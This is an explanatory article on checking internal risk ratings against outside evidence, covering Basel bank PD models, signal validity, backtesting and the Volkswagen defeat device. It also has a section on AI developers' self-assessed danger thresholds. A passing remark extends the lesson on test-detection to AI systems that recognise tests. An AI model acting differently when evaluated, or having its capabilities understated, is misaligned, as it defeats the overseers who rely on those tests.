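# Checking firms' internal risk ratings against independent evidence, from banks to AI developers

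## Internal risk models and why outsiders check them

An internal risk model is a method that a firm builds and runs to assign a number or level to its own risk. Banks use these models to estimate how many of their borrowers will fail to repay and how much the banks will then lose. Under international rules agreed in 2004, supervisors may let a bank use these estimates in calculating its capital requirement, the minimum funding, most of it shareholders' money, that it must have to absorb losses before depositors lose anything. A bank that rates its borrowers as safer needs less capital, so supervisors and researchers compare banks' ratings with evidence that the banks do not control, such as later defaults, other lenders' ratings of the same borrower and market prices. AI developers have more recently begun to rate the dangers of their own systems, and outsiders have the same reason to check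 those ratings against independent evidence.

### From a loan to a capital requirement

The bank rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which the central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries set up in 1975. National authorities turn its standards into law. Its first accord, of 1988, sorted assets into a few broad classes and gave each class a fixed risk weight, the percentage of a loan that counts towards the capital requirement. Plosser and Santos (2014) recount in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* that a corporate loan in good standing had a weight of 100% whoever the borrower was. The minimum capital was 8% of weighted assets, so €100 million lent to a company required €8 million of capital, whether the company was very solid or shaky.

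The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2004), known as Basel II, was meant to tie capital more closely to risk. It introduced the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, under which a bank, with its supervisor's approval, estimates the risk of its own loans. The Committee set one model for all banks and let them supply some of the parameters, rather than accepting the total produced by each bank's own credit models. *The Estimation Risk and the IRB Supervisory Formula* (Casellina, Landini and Uberti, 2021) contrasts this arrangement with the rules for trading risk, which gave banks more freedom.

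The model for a corporate loan uses four quantities. The probability of default (PD) is the estimated chance that the borrower defaults within a year. Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the loan that the bank expects to lose in a default, after selling collateral and recovering what it can. This estimate has to reflect a downturn, when collateral sells for less. Exposure at default is the amount the borrower would owe at default, including credit lines it has not yet drawn on but probably will. Maturity is the remaining life of the loan in years. In the simpler "foundation" version of the IRB approach, the bank estimates only the PD, and the 2004 rules set the LGD of an ordinary unsecured senior loan at 45% and the maturity at 2.5 years. Banks on the "advanced" version also estimate LGD and exposure.

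Multiplying PD by LGD gives the expected loss, which a bank should cover from its interest margin and its provisions. Capital is for the bad years. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out how the formula gets from one to the other:

K = [LGD × N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD × LGD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

K is the capital requirement as a share of the exposure, M is the maturity, N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. The long middle term builds on the economist Robert Merton's idea that a company defaults when the value of its assets falls below what it owes. G(PD) converts the PD into the number of standard deviations by which asset values would have to fall. The model then assumes that part of every company's fortunes depends on a single common factor, roughly the state of the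 economy, and R measures how strong that dependence is. Setting the common factor to a value so bad that it should occur once in a thousand years (the 0.999) gives the default rate to expect in such a year. Multiplying that rate by the LGD and subtracting the expected loss gives the unexpected loss that capital has to cover.

Neither R nor b is the bank's to choose. The Committee made both depend on the PD:

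R = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50))

b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

R falls from 24% for the safest borrowers towards 12% for the riskiest. The reasoning is that weak companies tend to fail because of their own problems, while strong ones fail mostly in a general downturn. (This ignores a deduction for small companies.) The term with b raises the capital required for longer loans, because the borrower has more time to deteriorate. It equals one at a maturity of one year, so it already increases the requirement at 2.5 years.

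Suppose a bank could defend a PD of either 0.5% or 1% for a fully drawn €100 million loan with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years. Among 200 such borrowers, the bank would expect one default a year at the lower PD and two at the higher.

| Step | PD 0.5% | PD 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the economy, R | 21.3% | 19.3% |
| Default rate in the once-in-a-thousand-years case | 9.8% | 14.0% |
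| Loss in that case (times LGD) | 4.40% | 6.31% |
| Minus expected loss | 0.23% | 0.45% |
| Unexpected loss | 4.17% | 5.86% |
| Maturity factor | 1.33 | 1.26 |
| Capital requirement, K | 5.57% | 7.39% |
| Risk weight (12.5 × K) | 69.6% | 92.3% |
| Capital on €100 million | €5.57 million | €7.39 million |

The risk weights agree with those in *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), an annex to the Basel II text. The factor of 12.5, the inverse of 8%, converts the result to the old scale, where a weight of 100% means €8 million of capital per €100 million lent.

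The Committee insisted that the capital this formula requires for a loan depend only on that loan and never on what else the bank owns, because accounting for each bank's whole portfolio would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. This also happens to be very useful to anyone checking a bank, since two banks holding equal shares of the same loan should arrive at the same capital figure. If they do not, they must have used different inputs.

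Banks still use the approach widely, though less than they did. In its report on the 2025 benchmarking exercise, the European Banking Authority reported that the IRB share of performing exposures at EU banks was slightly below half in June 2025, with 57.6% at the largest banks and 13.3% at smaller ones (EBA, 2026). More IRB lending has moved to the foundation version since revised Basel standards took effect in 2025. Under that version, banks estimate fewer numbers but still estimate the PD.

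### What a lower number is worth

Halving the PD in the example saves €1.82 million of capital, about a quarter, even if nothing about the borrower has changed. The capital that supports €100 million of lending at a PD of 1% would support about €133 million at 0.5%. The Basel Committee acknowledged that banks want to minimise capital because holding less frees resources for profitable investment. Plosser and Santos add that banks have discretion in how they use their models and face no specified penalty when a model performs badly. They also say the incentive reaches individual departments, because banks allocate capital internally and each unit must stay within its share.

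Understating a borrower's PD saves a bank more capital when the PD is low. Raising the PD from 0.5% to 1% adds almost 23 percentage points to the risk weight, while raising it from 2% to 2.5% adds about 7. To save as much on a risky borrower as on a safe one, the bank therefore has to understate the PD by much more. Capital is proportional to LGD, so a bank on the advanced version that lowers its LGD estimate from 45% to 40% saves a ninth of the capital at any PD.

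Strategic underreporting means reporting lower risk than the firm believes or could know, because the lower figure benefits the firm. The incentive alone does not show that banks do this; the evidence comes from default records and from lenders who share a borrower. A rating can also be too low because the bank has to estimate a long-run PD from a limited number of years. Casellina and colleagues showed by simulation that this estimation error by itself leads banks to underestimate how high default rates can go in a bad year, so even an honest bank can hold too little capital. The Committee had already given estimation error as one reason for the demanding 99.9% level. Its rules also require banks to add a margin of conservatism to their estimates, larger where data and methods are weaker, and EU law contains a similar requirement.

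Supervisors use the banks' numbers because the lender often knows things that nobody else does. It has the borrower's payment record and unpublished accounts, and it has probably spoken to the management. Many companies have no agency rating and no traded shares or bonds that an outsider could use to estimate their risk. Under the Basel II alternative for banks without internal models, an unrated company got a weight of 100%, so two unrated borrowers with true PDs of 0.5% and 1% would each have required €8 million of capital. Under the IRB approach, their requirements can differ, and a lender that knows which borrower is riskier then has a reason to charge them differently. Supervisors who ignored the bank's private knowledge would lose this distinction, but if they simply believe the bank, it can reduce its capital requirement by choosing a lower PD. The compromise remains in the Committee's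 current standards, published by its host, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Approved banks may rely on their own estimates, subject to conditions, but in some cases must use a value that the supervisor sets.

### Validation, supervisory review and cross-checks

People in banking use "validation" loosely for several activities that produce quite different evidence.

Under the Basel Committee's 2004 rules, a bank must validate its own ratings by comparing, at least once a year, the default rate in each grade with the probability of default it had assigned to that grade. It must write down in advance how large a deviation would call the estimates into question, and raise the estimates if defaults stay higher than expected. This work is demanding and can teach a bank a lot, but the bank picks the statistical methods, keeps the data and sets the standard for failure, all under the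 same incentive that shaped the rating.

In a supervisory review, officials examine whether the bank's systems and controls are good enough to support a capital calculation. The largest effort of this sort in Europe was the European Central Bank's targeted review of internal models between 2016 and 2020, which by the count of Casellina and colleagues involved about 200 on-site investigations. Reviewers can catch a badly built model, missing data or a rule that the bank applies inconsistently. What they mostly look at is the method and the bank's own records, and a well-documented method can still give PDs that are too low. (It can go the other way too: a messy procedure may happen to produce accurate figures.)

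A cross-check compares a firm's internal rating with an outside signal, which is evidence about the same risk that the firm neither produces nor controls. For a bank's rating of a borrower, the signal could be another bank's probability of default (PD) for that borrower, or the price at which investors trade the borrower's debt, provided the bank being checked cannot move that price. A gap between the two figures may come from underreporting, honest error on either side, or the outside signal measuring something slightly different.

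A comparison is a cross-check if its evidence comes from outside the bank, whoever does the comparing. Banks can therefore cross-check themselves, and the 2004 rules require them to use relevant external data. Many comparisons that look external are not. For example, EBA analysts recently compared the PDs that banks estimate for capital purposes with those that the same banks estimate for their accounts. For corporate lending on the advanced version, the accounting figure at the median bank was about 81% of the regulatory one. The regulatory figure includes floors and margins of conservatism, which probably explains part of the difference, and it should also react less to the current state of the economy. The comparison is useful, but each bank produced both of its own figures, so if it has misjudged its borrowers, both could be wrong in the same direction.

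EU law comes closer to a real cross-check through benchmarking, in which supervisors collect the estimates of all banks on the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach every year and study how much those estimates vary. The value of the comparison depends on whether the banks are rating similar risks, since a bank with safer customers should report lower probabilities of default.

### Threshold ratings at AI developers

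Companies that build the most capable AI systems now publish ratings of their own. They usually do this under a frontier safety framework, a company policy that names certain dangers, describes the levels of capability at which each becomes serious, and sets out what the company will do when a system reaches one. The developer tests the system and declares which levels it has reached. This declaration is a threshold rating, one kind of capability report, which is a statement a developer publishes about what its system can do. Hazard reports instead cover how likely the system is to cause harm, given its behaviour and safeguards.

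OpenAI used such a scale in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), naming GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and the higher CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but said that without safeguards the model could give significant help to well-resourced attackers. A model's rating therefore depends heavily on how the company words the threshold.

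An AI developer is in a fairly similar position to the bank. It knows its system better than outsiders do, and it decides the rating. A higher rating can be expensive, because it is supposed to trigger stronger safeguards and possibly a pause in development or release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The study came from SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk management. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The scoring involves judgement and covers written commitments, so a company may do more or less in practice than its framework promises.

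These ratings are harder to check than banks' ratings, partly because threshold levels are only ordinal. "Critical" is worse than "High", the level below it at OpenAI, but nobody can say by how much, and one cannot sensibly average two levels or express a gap as a percentage. A PD, by contrast, is a number on a scale that means the same at every bank, and the formula converts an error in it into euros.

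The developers also write their own definitions. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and that thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Two developers that give similar systems different ratings may just have set different thresholds, whereas two banks that disagree about a borrower are at least answering the same question. Several companies also measure risk relative to competitors, and the SaferAI team warns that standards could then weaken across the industry without any one company appearing to fall behind.

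Banks have to test their estimates on long histories, ideally covering at least one full business cycle, and defaults are common enough that these histories contain many. AI developers' frameworks deal with events that have never happened or have happened too rarely to estimate a rate. Some of these events could be irreversible, so nobody would want to wait for more data.

Checks on AI developers are also weaker than those on banks. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, which is a routine check on a bank's models. A possible counterpart to the supervisor's review is California's SB-53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. But the state would be enforcing a text the developer wrote, and according to Stelling and colleagues it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

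## What makes an outside signal a valid check

Checking a bank's rating of a borrower requires an outside signal to compare it with. Comparisons with another bank's probability of default (PD), a rating agency's grade and a bond price will often give different results, because some of the gap between the rating and the signal comes from the signal rather than the bank. We can use a simple measurement model to work out what the gap can reveal about the bank, and most of the conditions for a valid signal follow from that model.

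### What a gap measures

Let T be the true risk of a borrower, here its chance of default within a year, which nobody can observe. Call the bank's rating X₁ and the outside signal X₂:

X₁ = T + b₁ + e₁

X₂ = T + b₂ + e₂

Each b is a bias, which is the same for every borrower. Each e is an error that differs from borrower to borrower and averages out to zero. Subtracting the signal from the rating gives the gap:

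X₁ − X₂ = (b₁ − b₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

The gap no longer includes the true risk, so a checker can calculate it without knowing that risk. Over many borrowers the errors roughly cancel, and the average gap approaches b₁ − b₂, the bank's bias minus the signal's, which equals the bank's bias only if the signal has none.

The numbers in this table are invented. The bank understates every PD by 0.5 percentage points and the signal is 0.3 points too low, with some additional error in both.

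| Borrower | True PD | Bank's rating | Outside signal | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | +0.1 |
| B | 2.0% | 1.3% | 1.9% | −0.6 |
| C | 3.0% | 2.4% | 2.8% | −0.4 |
| D | 4.0% | 3.6% | 3.5% | +0.1 |
| Average | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.2% | −0.2 |

A checker who trusted this signal would conclude that the bank's ratings were 0.2 points too low on average, when they are 0.5 points too low. If the signal had been 0.3 points too high instead, the average gap would have been −0.8, and the checker would have overstated the bank's error. Adding more borrowers would not help, because averaging removes random errors but not bias. The checker has to test the signal against cases where the true answer is known, or at least better established.

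Errors that the bank and the outside signal share are harder to notice. Suppose a company hides debts from its published accounts, and both the bank and the outside rater rely on those accounts. Both might put its PD at 1% when it is really 4%. The gap between their estimates would be zero, even though both are three percentage points too low. Shared errors cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other, so close agreement may mean that both are accurate or that both have made the same mistake.

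A third rater helps if its errors are independent of the other two. Write v₁, v₂ and v₃ for the variance of each rater's errors (the average squared error), and V₁₂ for the variance of the gap between raters 1 and 2. When errors are independent, V₁₂ = v₁ + v₂, and the other two pairs work the same way. Three equations are enough to find three unknowns:

v₁ = (V₁₂ + V₁₃ − V₂₃) / 2

With invented values of 0.05 for V₁₂, 0.13 for V₁₃ and 0.10 for V₂₃, v₁ is 0.04, v₂ is 0.01 and v₃ is 0.09. The typical errors are the square roots of these variances, or 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points. With only two raters, the checker would know that the bank's and the signal's error variances add up to 0.05, but not how to divide that total between them.

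If raters 1 and 2 share some of their error, their ratings lie closer together than they should, and the formula assigns the shared error to rater 3, which does not have it. A rater that works independently while the other two copy each other therefore looks like the least reliable of the three. A third rater also cannot reveal how biased any one rater is, because each comparison still gives only the difference between two raters' biases. If two raters agree and the bank is half a point lower, either the bank is too low or the other two are too high. In the Basel Committee's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005), Vichett Oung of France's banking supervisor similarly writes that comparing estimates within a peer group of banks can identify outliers but cannot determine whether the estimates are accurate.

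### The same quantity, horizon and population

The model assumes that both raters are trying to measure the same T, which is often false. A borrower with a 1% chance of default each year has about a 2% chance over two years, so a two-year signal would make an accurate one-year PD look far too low. Raters may also define default differently. For example, one may include any payment 90 days late, and the other only bankruptcies.

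Rating scales also cause problems, because a checker usually has to translate grades to a common scale before comparing them, often by matching each grade's average PD. Oung gives a small example where this puts some borrowers with a PD of 5% into a grade labelled 2%. Even a correctly defined grade covering PDs from 1% to 2% need not average 1.5%, since its borrowers may cluster at one end.

The test is to recalculate the gap using only borrowers that both raters cover, with the same definition and horizon for both, and see how much of it remains. Identifying these shared borrowers takes some work; Oung suggests matching them by tax codes or credit register identifiers.

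Probably the most common false alarm in banking comes from comparing a long-run average probability of default (PD) with a PD for current conditions. A company's chance of default falls in a boom and rises in a slump. For capital purposes, banks estimate the average over good and bad years, whereas bond and share prices react to current conditions. The two figures will therefore differ nearly all the time, even when both are right.

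In a hypothetical cycle, a group of borrowers has a probability of default (PD) of 1% in six good years and 3.5% in four bad ones, for a long-run average of 2%. If a bank correctly reports 2% throughout and is checked against a perfectly accurate signal of current conditions, it appears to overstate risk by one point in the good years and understate it by 1.5 points in the bad ones. A bank that reports 1.4% understates the long-run average by 0.6 points, but it looks cautious in the good years because its figure is above the signal.

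How a bank sorts its borrowers complicates this further. Erik Heitfield of the US Federal Reserve, in the same Basel Committee volume, distinguishes two extremes. Under a "point-in-time" system, the bank moves borrowers to better or worse grades as the economy changes, so each grade's expected default rate stays about the same. Under a "through-the-cycle" system, most borrowers keep their grade, and each grade's expected default rate rises and falls with the economy. A long-run average default rate therefore describes this year's risk fairly well for a point-in-time grade, but for a through-the-cycle grade it is too high in good years and too low in bad ones.

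Most rating systems fall somewhere between point-in-time and through-the-cycle. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Probability of default in IRB approaches* (2021) treats the two as ends of a spectrum. An earlier version (2013) explains that a downturn pushes borrowers at a point-in-time bank into lower grades, which raises the bank's capital requirement. Rating agencies are mostly nearer the through-the-cycle end. Heitfield cites a survey of large US banks by William Treacy and Mark Carey, who found that the banks paid more attention to current conditions than the agencies did. If so, the agency grade that matches a given bank grade will change from year to year, and a checker who uses a fixed conversion will find gaps that don't reflect any misjudgement.

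One way to tell a difference in method from a bias is to follow the gap over time. A gap that comes from comparing long-run with current PDs should change sign as the economy turns, while a steady bias should remain after averaging over a whole cycle. Data for a whole cycle are rarely available. Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data*, compared the PDs that EU banks reported for smaller companies with the default rates that followed, using data from 2017 to 2024. The PDs were 1.5 times the default rates on average, and between 1.2 and 1.9 times in individual years. This doesn't by itself show that the banks were cautious, because accurate long-run PDs would also exceed the default rates if those years were milder than the long-run average. The average also lets cautious banks offset lax ones. At the tenth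 percentile of banks, the reported PD was about half the default rate, and at the ninetieth it was about seven times the default rate.

### Independence, numbers and selection

To be a valid check, a signal has to come from separate data and from someone who does not gain from the same mistake. Oung notes that banks frequently use outside references to calibrate their own probabilities of default (PDs). If a bank has set its PDs to match an agency's historical default rates, comparing them with that agency's ratings mostly tests whether the bank copied the rates correctly. To look for this kind of dependence, checkers can trace the inputs of both figures and check whether the bank's ratings tend to move shortly after the signal does. After some defaults, they can also check whether both raters missed the same ones.

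Separate incentives are just as important. Another bank that lends to the same company may have its own data and staff, but it too saves capital by reporting a low PD. If both banks understate the PD by the same amount, the average gap between their estimates is zero. A supervisor can create the same problem by announcing a preferred benchmark, because banks then have a reason to move their estimates towards it whatever they believe. Oung listed such herding, and gaming in the choice of benchmark, among the questions that still needed research.

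There must also be enough cases to detect a gap of the size that matters. Suppose a checker accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of size d. With independent cases, the number needed is roughly

n = 7.85 × V / d²

where V is the variance of the gap between borrowers. For the invented V₁₂ of 0.05, detecting a gap of 0.1 percentage points takes about 40 borrowers and detecting one of 0.05 takes about 160. Checkers should do this calculation before they look at the results, since otherwise they may mistake a sample that was too small to find anything for a clean result.

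Real cases are seldom independent, because a recession affects many borrowers at once. If the gaps of any two borrowers have a correlation of r, then n borrowers provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. At a correlation of only 0.05, a thousand borrowers provide about as much information as 20 independent ones. Defaults are also rare. Among 200 borrowers with a true PD of 0.5%, two or more would default in about 26% of years even if defaults were uncorrelated, and two is the number expected at a PD of 1%. Statistical tests on default records have to account for both correlation and rarity.

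The firm also should not choose which cases are checked. In the table of invented ratings, a bank that submitted only borrowers A and D would show an average gap of +0.1 and appear slightly cautious, although it understates every PD in the table. A selection can mislead even if the firm didn't intend it to. Banks choose which loans to pledge to a central bank as collateral, for instance, and their ratings of those loans may not resemble their ratings of the rest. The best protection is for the checker to draw a random sample from a complete list. If the firm has already supplied the cases, the checker can compare them with the omitted ones by size, industry and age, and ask for some of those too.

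### Volkswagen's diesel cars

A check that measures the right quantity with an accurate instrument on a random sample still fails if the firm can tell when it is being measured and behave differently during that time. The best-known example is car emissions testing.

American regulators certified diesel cars in a laboratory, where each car ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Later checks on cars with at least 50,000 miles also used rollers, and no rule required road tests of ordinary cars. Anything that made a car behave unusually on rollers would therefore affect both results, which is an example of the shared error in the model.

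After European researchers found diesel cars emitting four to seven times the permitted nitrogen oxides (NOx) on the road, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to study diesel cars in the United States. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes the study. The researchers fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on five routes in California, covering motorways, city streets and a mountain road. They rented two cars from separate agencies and got the third from a private owner, so no manufacturer had prepared them. One city route largely followed the Los Angeles streets on which engineers had based the laboratory test's driving pattern.

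The limit for NOx was 0.043 grams per kilometre. Two of the cars also went to the certification laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), where they passed, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre. On the road, the first emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the second 5 to 20 times. The team also drove the second car nearly 4,000 km from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. It averaged about six times the limit on that trip, although it stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h.

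Thompson and colleagues had ruled out several innocent explanations. They ran their portable instrument alongside the laboratory's equipment on the second car, and it read 0.015 grams where the laboratory read 0.018. The instrument's bias was therefore small and, if anything, in the car's favour, at least at such low emissions. Scans had found no engine faults. The engines were warm on the road, which should have reduced NOx compared with a laboratory test that includes a cold start. Unlike in the laboratory, the cars carried heavy equipment and climbed real hills. But the third car drove most of the same routes and stayed at or below the limit on all except the mountain road, where it emitted about ten times the limit. The roads are therefore unlikely to explain the other two cars' results in the city and on the motorway, though the mountain result suggests that a car can greatly exceed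 its limit in demanding conditions.

The study team found a gap but did not say what caused it. They named no manufacturers and limited their conclusions to the three cars. The ICCT (2014) combined the American results with European data, for 15 cars and 97 trips in all, but the cause could not be established from the larger sample either.

CARB and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) investigated the results and demanded an explanation from Volkswagen. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that Volkswagen had made the two high-emitting cars. According to CARB's *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*, the company admitted in early September 2015 that it had installed a "defeat device", software that detected an official test and switched the emission controls fully on only during the test. In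 normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. About 482,000 of them had been sold in the United States since 2008, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

Checkers can test for recognition by repeating the measurement without the features that give the official test away and seeing whether the result changes. Thompson and colleagues did this, in effect, by testing cars on the road instead of on rollers. The project was cheap, with an award of about $69,000 according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The same precaution applies to AI systems that recognise tests and to any bank that knows in advance which loans an inspector will examine. A firm may also be able to influence the signal directly, for example by trading in a bond whose price the checker uses. Checkers should then leave out periods when the firm was active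 in that market and see whether the gap changes.

However accurate a signal is, it must also arrive in time for someone to act on it, and the Volkswagen check did badly on this condition. The first affected cars were from the 2009 model year. The university team was testing on the road by May 2013 and published its report in May 2014, and the EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September 2015 (EPA, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*). By then some of the cars had been on the road for about seven years. Checkers can test a signal for timeliness by going back to known failures and comparing the date on which the signal would first have shown a worrying gap with the last date on which action would still have helped.

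For bank loans, the need for a timely signal conflicts with the need for many observations over a full cycle. A supervisor who waits ten years for a good estimate of the long-run default rate may leave a bank short of capital for most of that time. Market prices are available every day, but they reflect current conditions and anything else that moves the market. A supervisor can sensibly use market prices as grounds for questions or temporary precautions, and wait for the default-rate estimate before deciding that the bank's model is wrong.

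## Testing ratings against what later happened

The most direct test of a probability of default (PD) is to wait a year and count the defaults. This is called a backtest, and its independent evidence is whether borrowers pay. The bank still has some influence over the count. A borrower is in default once a payment is more than 90 days late or the bank thinks the borrower is unlikely to pay, and the second condition depends on the bank's judgement. A lender may also be able to keep a struggling company out of default for a while by easing the terms of its loan.

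### Counting defaults in one grade

The checker starts with the borrowers on the bank's books on 1 January and the probability of default (PD) each had on that date. Using later PDs would let a bank downgrade a failing company in November and claim to have foreseen its default in December. For each grade, the checker counts the borrowers that default during the year, counting each once however many loans it has, and divides by the number in that grade at the start.

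Even an accurate PD will rarely match the default rate exactly, so the checker has to work out how large a difference chance could produce. The usual method, a one-sided binomial test, assumes the PD is right and calculates the probability of at least as many defaults as occurred. If that probability is below a limit set in advance, commonly 5%, the grade fails. The test is one-sided because supervisors mainly want to find PDs that are too low. A bank that overstates its risk may lend less or charge more, but it holds more capital than it needs.

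Suppose a grade has 1,000 borrowers and a PD of 1%, and 17 of them default when the bank expected 10. If each borrower's default is independent of the others, the probability of 17 or more is

P(17 or more) = Σ C(1,000, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(1,000 − k), summed from k = 17 to 1,000

where C(1,000, k) is the number of ways to pick k borrowers out of 1,000. The sum is about 2.6%, so the grade fails. For large grades there is a shortcut, which gives the highest default rate that chance would normally produce:

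threshold = PD + 1.645 × √(PD × (1 − PD) / n)

Here the threshold is 1.52%, so the grade fails at 16 defaults or more.

The threshold moves closer to the PD as the number of borrowers in the grade grows. A 2026 European Banking Authority (EBA) staff paper by Casellina and colleagues gives the example of a grade with a PD of 0.83% and a default rate of 0.92%. It passes with 500 or 3,000 borrowers but fails with 50,000. A failure therefore means that the PD is probably too low, but the difference may be too small to matter much.

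### When defaults come together

To allow for defaults that come together in a recession, the test can borrow the common factor from the capital formula. The strength of each company's dependence on it, R, is known as the asset correlation. In a very large grade, individual bad luck averages out and the default rate depends only on the common factor. The probability that the default rate stays at or below some level x is then

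P(default rate ≤ x) = N( (√(1 − R) × G(x) − G(PD)) / √R )

where N is again the cumulative normal distribution and G its inverse. With R at 5%, a PD of 1% and x at 1.7%, G(x) is −2.120 and G(PD) is −2.326. The expression in the outer brackets comes to 1.16, and N(1.16) is about 88%. The probability of a default rate above 1.7% is therefore about 12%, and the grade that failed now passes. The formula slightly understates the role of chance in a grade of only 1,000, where individual luck still counts. A full calculation gives about 15%, which leads to the same verdict.

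Bad years for defaults also tend to follow bad years. Casellina and colleagues model this by setting each year's common factor equal to a fraction of the previous year's plus a new shock. If that fraction is 80%, the variance of the common factor is about 2.8 times as large as it would be without persistence. For a test on a single year, this has the same effect as raising the asset correlation from 5% to about 13%.

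That effect depends on how the model is written. Other versions use smaller shocks, so that the common factor varies no more than it would without persistence. Persistence then makes no difference to the test on a single year, although it still makes bad years cluster. Casellina and colleagues chose their version to show how severe the ordinary test is, and do not claim that it is more realistic.

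Each correction also makes it easier for a bank to pass with PDs that are too low. The table uses the same grade of 1,000 borrowers, and its second and third rows use the large-grade formula. The last column assumes a true PD of 2%, twice what the bank reported.

| Assumption | Chance of 17 or more defaults if the PD of 1% is right | Defaults needed to fail | Chance of failing if the true PD is 2% |
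|---|---|---|---|
| Independent defaults | 2.6% | 16 | about 85% |
| Asset correlation 5% | 12% | 23 | 34% |
| Asset correlation 5%, persistence 80% | 17% | 32 | 19% |

If defaults are correlated, one year's count is weak evidence for or against a bank's PDs. The ordinary test can reject a sound model after an unlucky year, while the corrected test passes a bank that halves its PDs in most years. The result depends heavily on the correlation, R. The capital formula uses 19.3% for a PD of 1%, and at that value the grade would fail only at 38 defaults. A higher R makes the capital requirement more cautious but the backtest more lenient, because it raises the number of defaults needed to fail.

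### Small-business loans at 45 European banks

Casellina and colleagues ran these tests on loans to small and medium-sized companies at 45 EU banks from 2017 to 2024. Data from 2021 onward came from a supervisory form on which banks report each grade's number of borrowers, PD and default rate. Earlier data came from the EBA's annual benchmarking exercise. They tested each grade at each bank in each year, which gave 2,250 cases. Grades had 3,670 borrowers on average, but half had 1,140 or fewer.

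They measured the share of lending in grades that failed and the effect on the Tier 1 ratio, which is a bank's highest-quality capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. To calculate that effect in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), they replaced each failing probability of default (PD) with the lowest one that would have passed, and recalculated the risk weights.

| Test | Failing grades (of 2,250) | Share of lending in failing grades | Fall in the Tier 1 ratio |
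|---|---|---|---|
| Independent defaults | 301 | 16.7% | 10.3 basis points |
| Asset correlation 5%, persistence 40% | 127 | 5.5% | not reported |
| Asset correlation 5%, persistence 80% | 83 | 3.5% | 3.8 basis points |
| Asset correlation 10%, persistence 80% | 64 | 2.9% | not reported |

The headline corrected figure of about 3% comes from the last two rows. Casellina and colleagues took those correlations from earlier research, since eight years of data are too few to estimate them. Their own data suggested a persistence of around 40%, which gives 5.5% at the lower asset correlation and 3.5% at the higher one. They chose 80% to show the full range of possible results.

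Even if every PD had been exactly right, a test with a 5% limit would fail about 112 of 2,250 grades by chance. The uncorrected test failed 301, but it raises too many false alarms when defaults are correlated. In one simulation with 10,000 borrowers, a PD of 5% and an asset correlation of 5%, it failed a correctly rated grade 37% of the time. With the strongest corrections, fewer than 112 grades failed. The corrected results are therefore not evidence of widespread understatement. However, the corrected test misses many PDs that are too low, so the true share of lending with such PDs may be above 3%.

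The effect on capital is small for the banking system as a whole, which had an average Tier 1 ratio of 15.7%, but larger at some banks. At the worst affected bank, all small-business lending was in failing grades in every year from 2021 to 2023, and even after averaging over the whole period, the uncorrected test implied a fall of 138 basis points in the Tier 1 ratio. A single large grade can also change the overall share of lending in failing grades. One grade, with about €29 billion of loans and 9,493 borrowers, failed because 1.75% of its borrowers defaulted against a PD of 1.54%. Raising that PD by less than 0.04 percentage points would have been enough for the grade to pass, and the share of lending in failing grades in 2023 would then have been 13.5% instead of 17.2%.

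It is easier to tell bad luck from a bad model with several years of data than with one, so Casellina and colleagues also tested each grade's second-highest annual default rate. This keeps a single exceptional year from deciding the result. With eight years of data, a PD of 1% and an asset correlation of 5%, a grade fails if that rate is above 2.27%. On this test, 16.1% of lending was in failing grades, compared with 3% on the corrected single-year test. But the multi-year test ignores persistence. In simulations with a persistence of 40%, it wrongly failed about 11% of grades rather than the intended 5%. The 16.1% is therefore probably too high, but the true share may still be above 3%.

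Failures have become less common. On the uncorrected test, the share of lending in failing grades fell from 23.2% in 2017 to 12.1% in 2024. On the test with 5% correlation and 80% persistence, no grade failed in 2024. Casellina and colleagues suggest that banks now report better data and add larger safety margins to their PDs. They propose that supervisors publish such results regularly. Banks already have to disclose how their PDs compare with default rates, so outsiders could try similar tests.

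### German loans under two sets of rules

A backtest can show that PDs were too low without showing why. To test whether the capital rules contributed, a researcher needs loans that are rated the same way but whose ratings don't affect capital. Germany's introduction of the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach provided such loans. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), the working paper that preceded the 2022 journal version, used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million.

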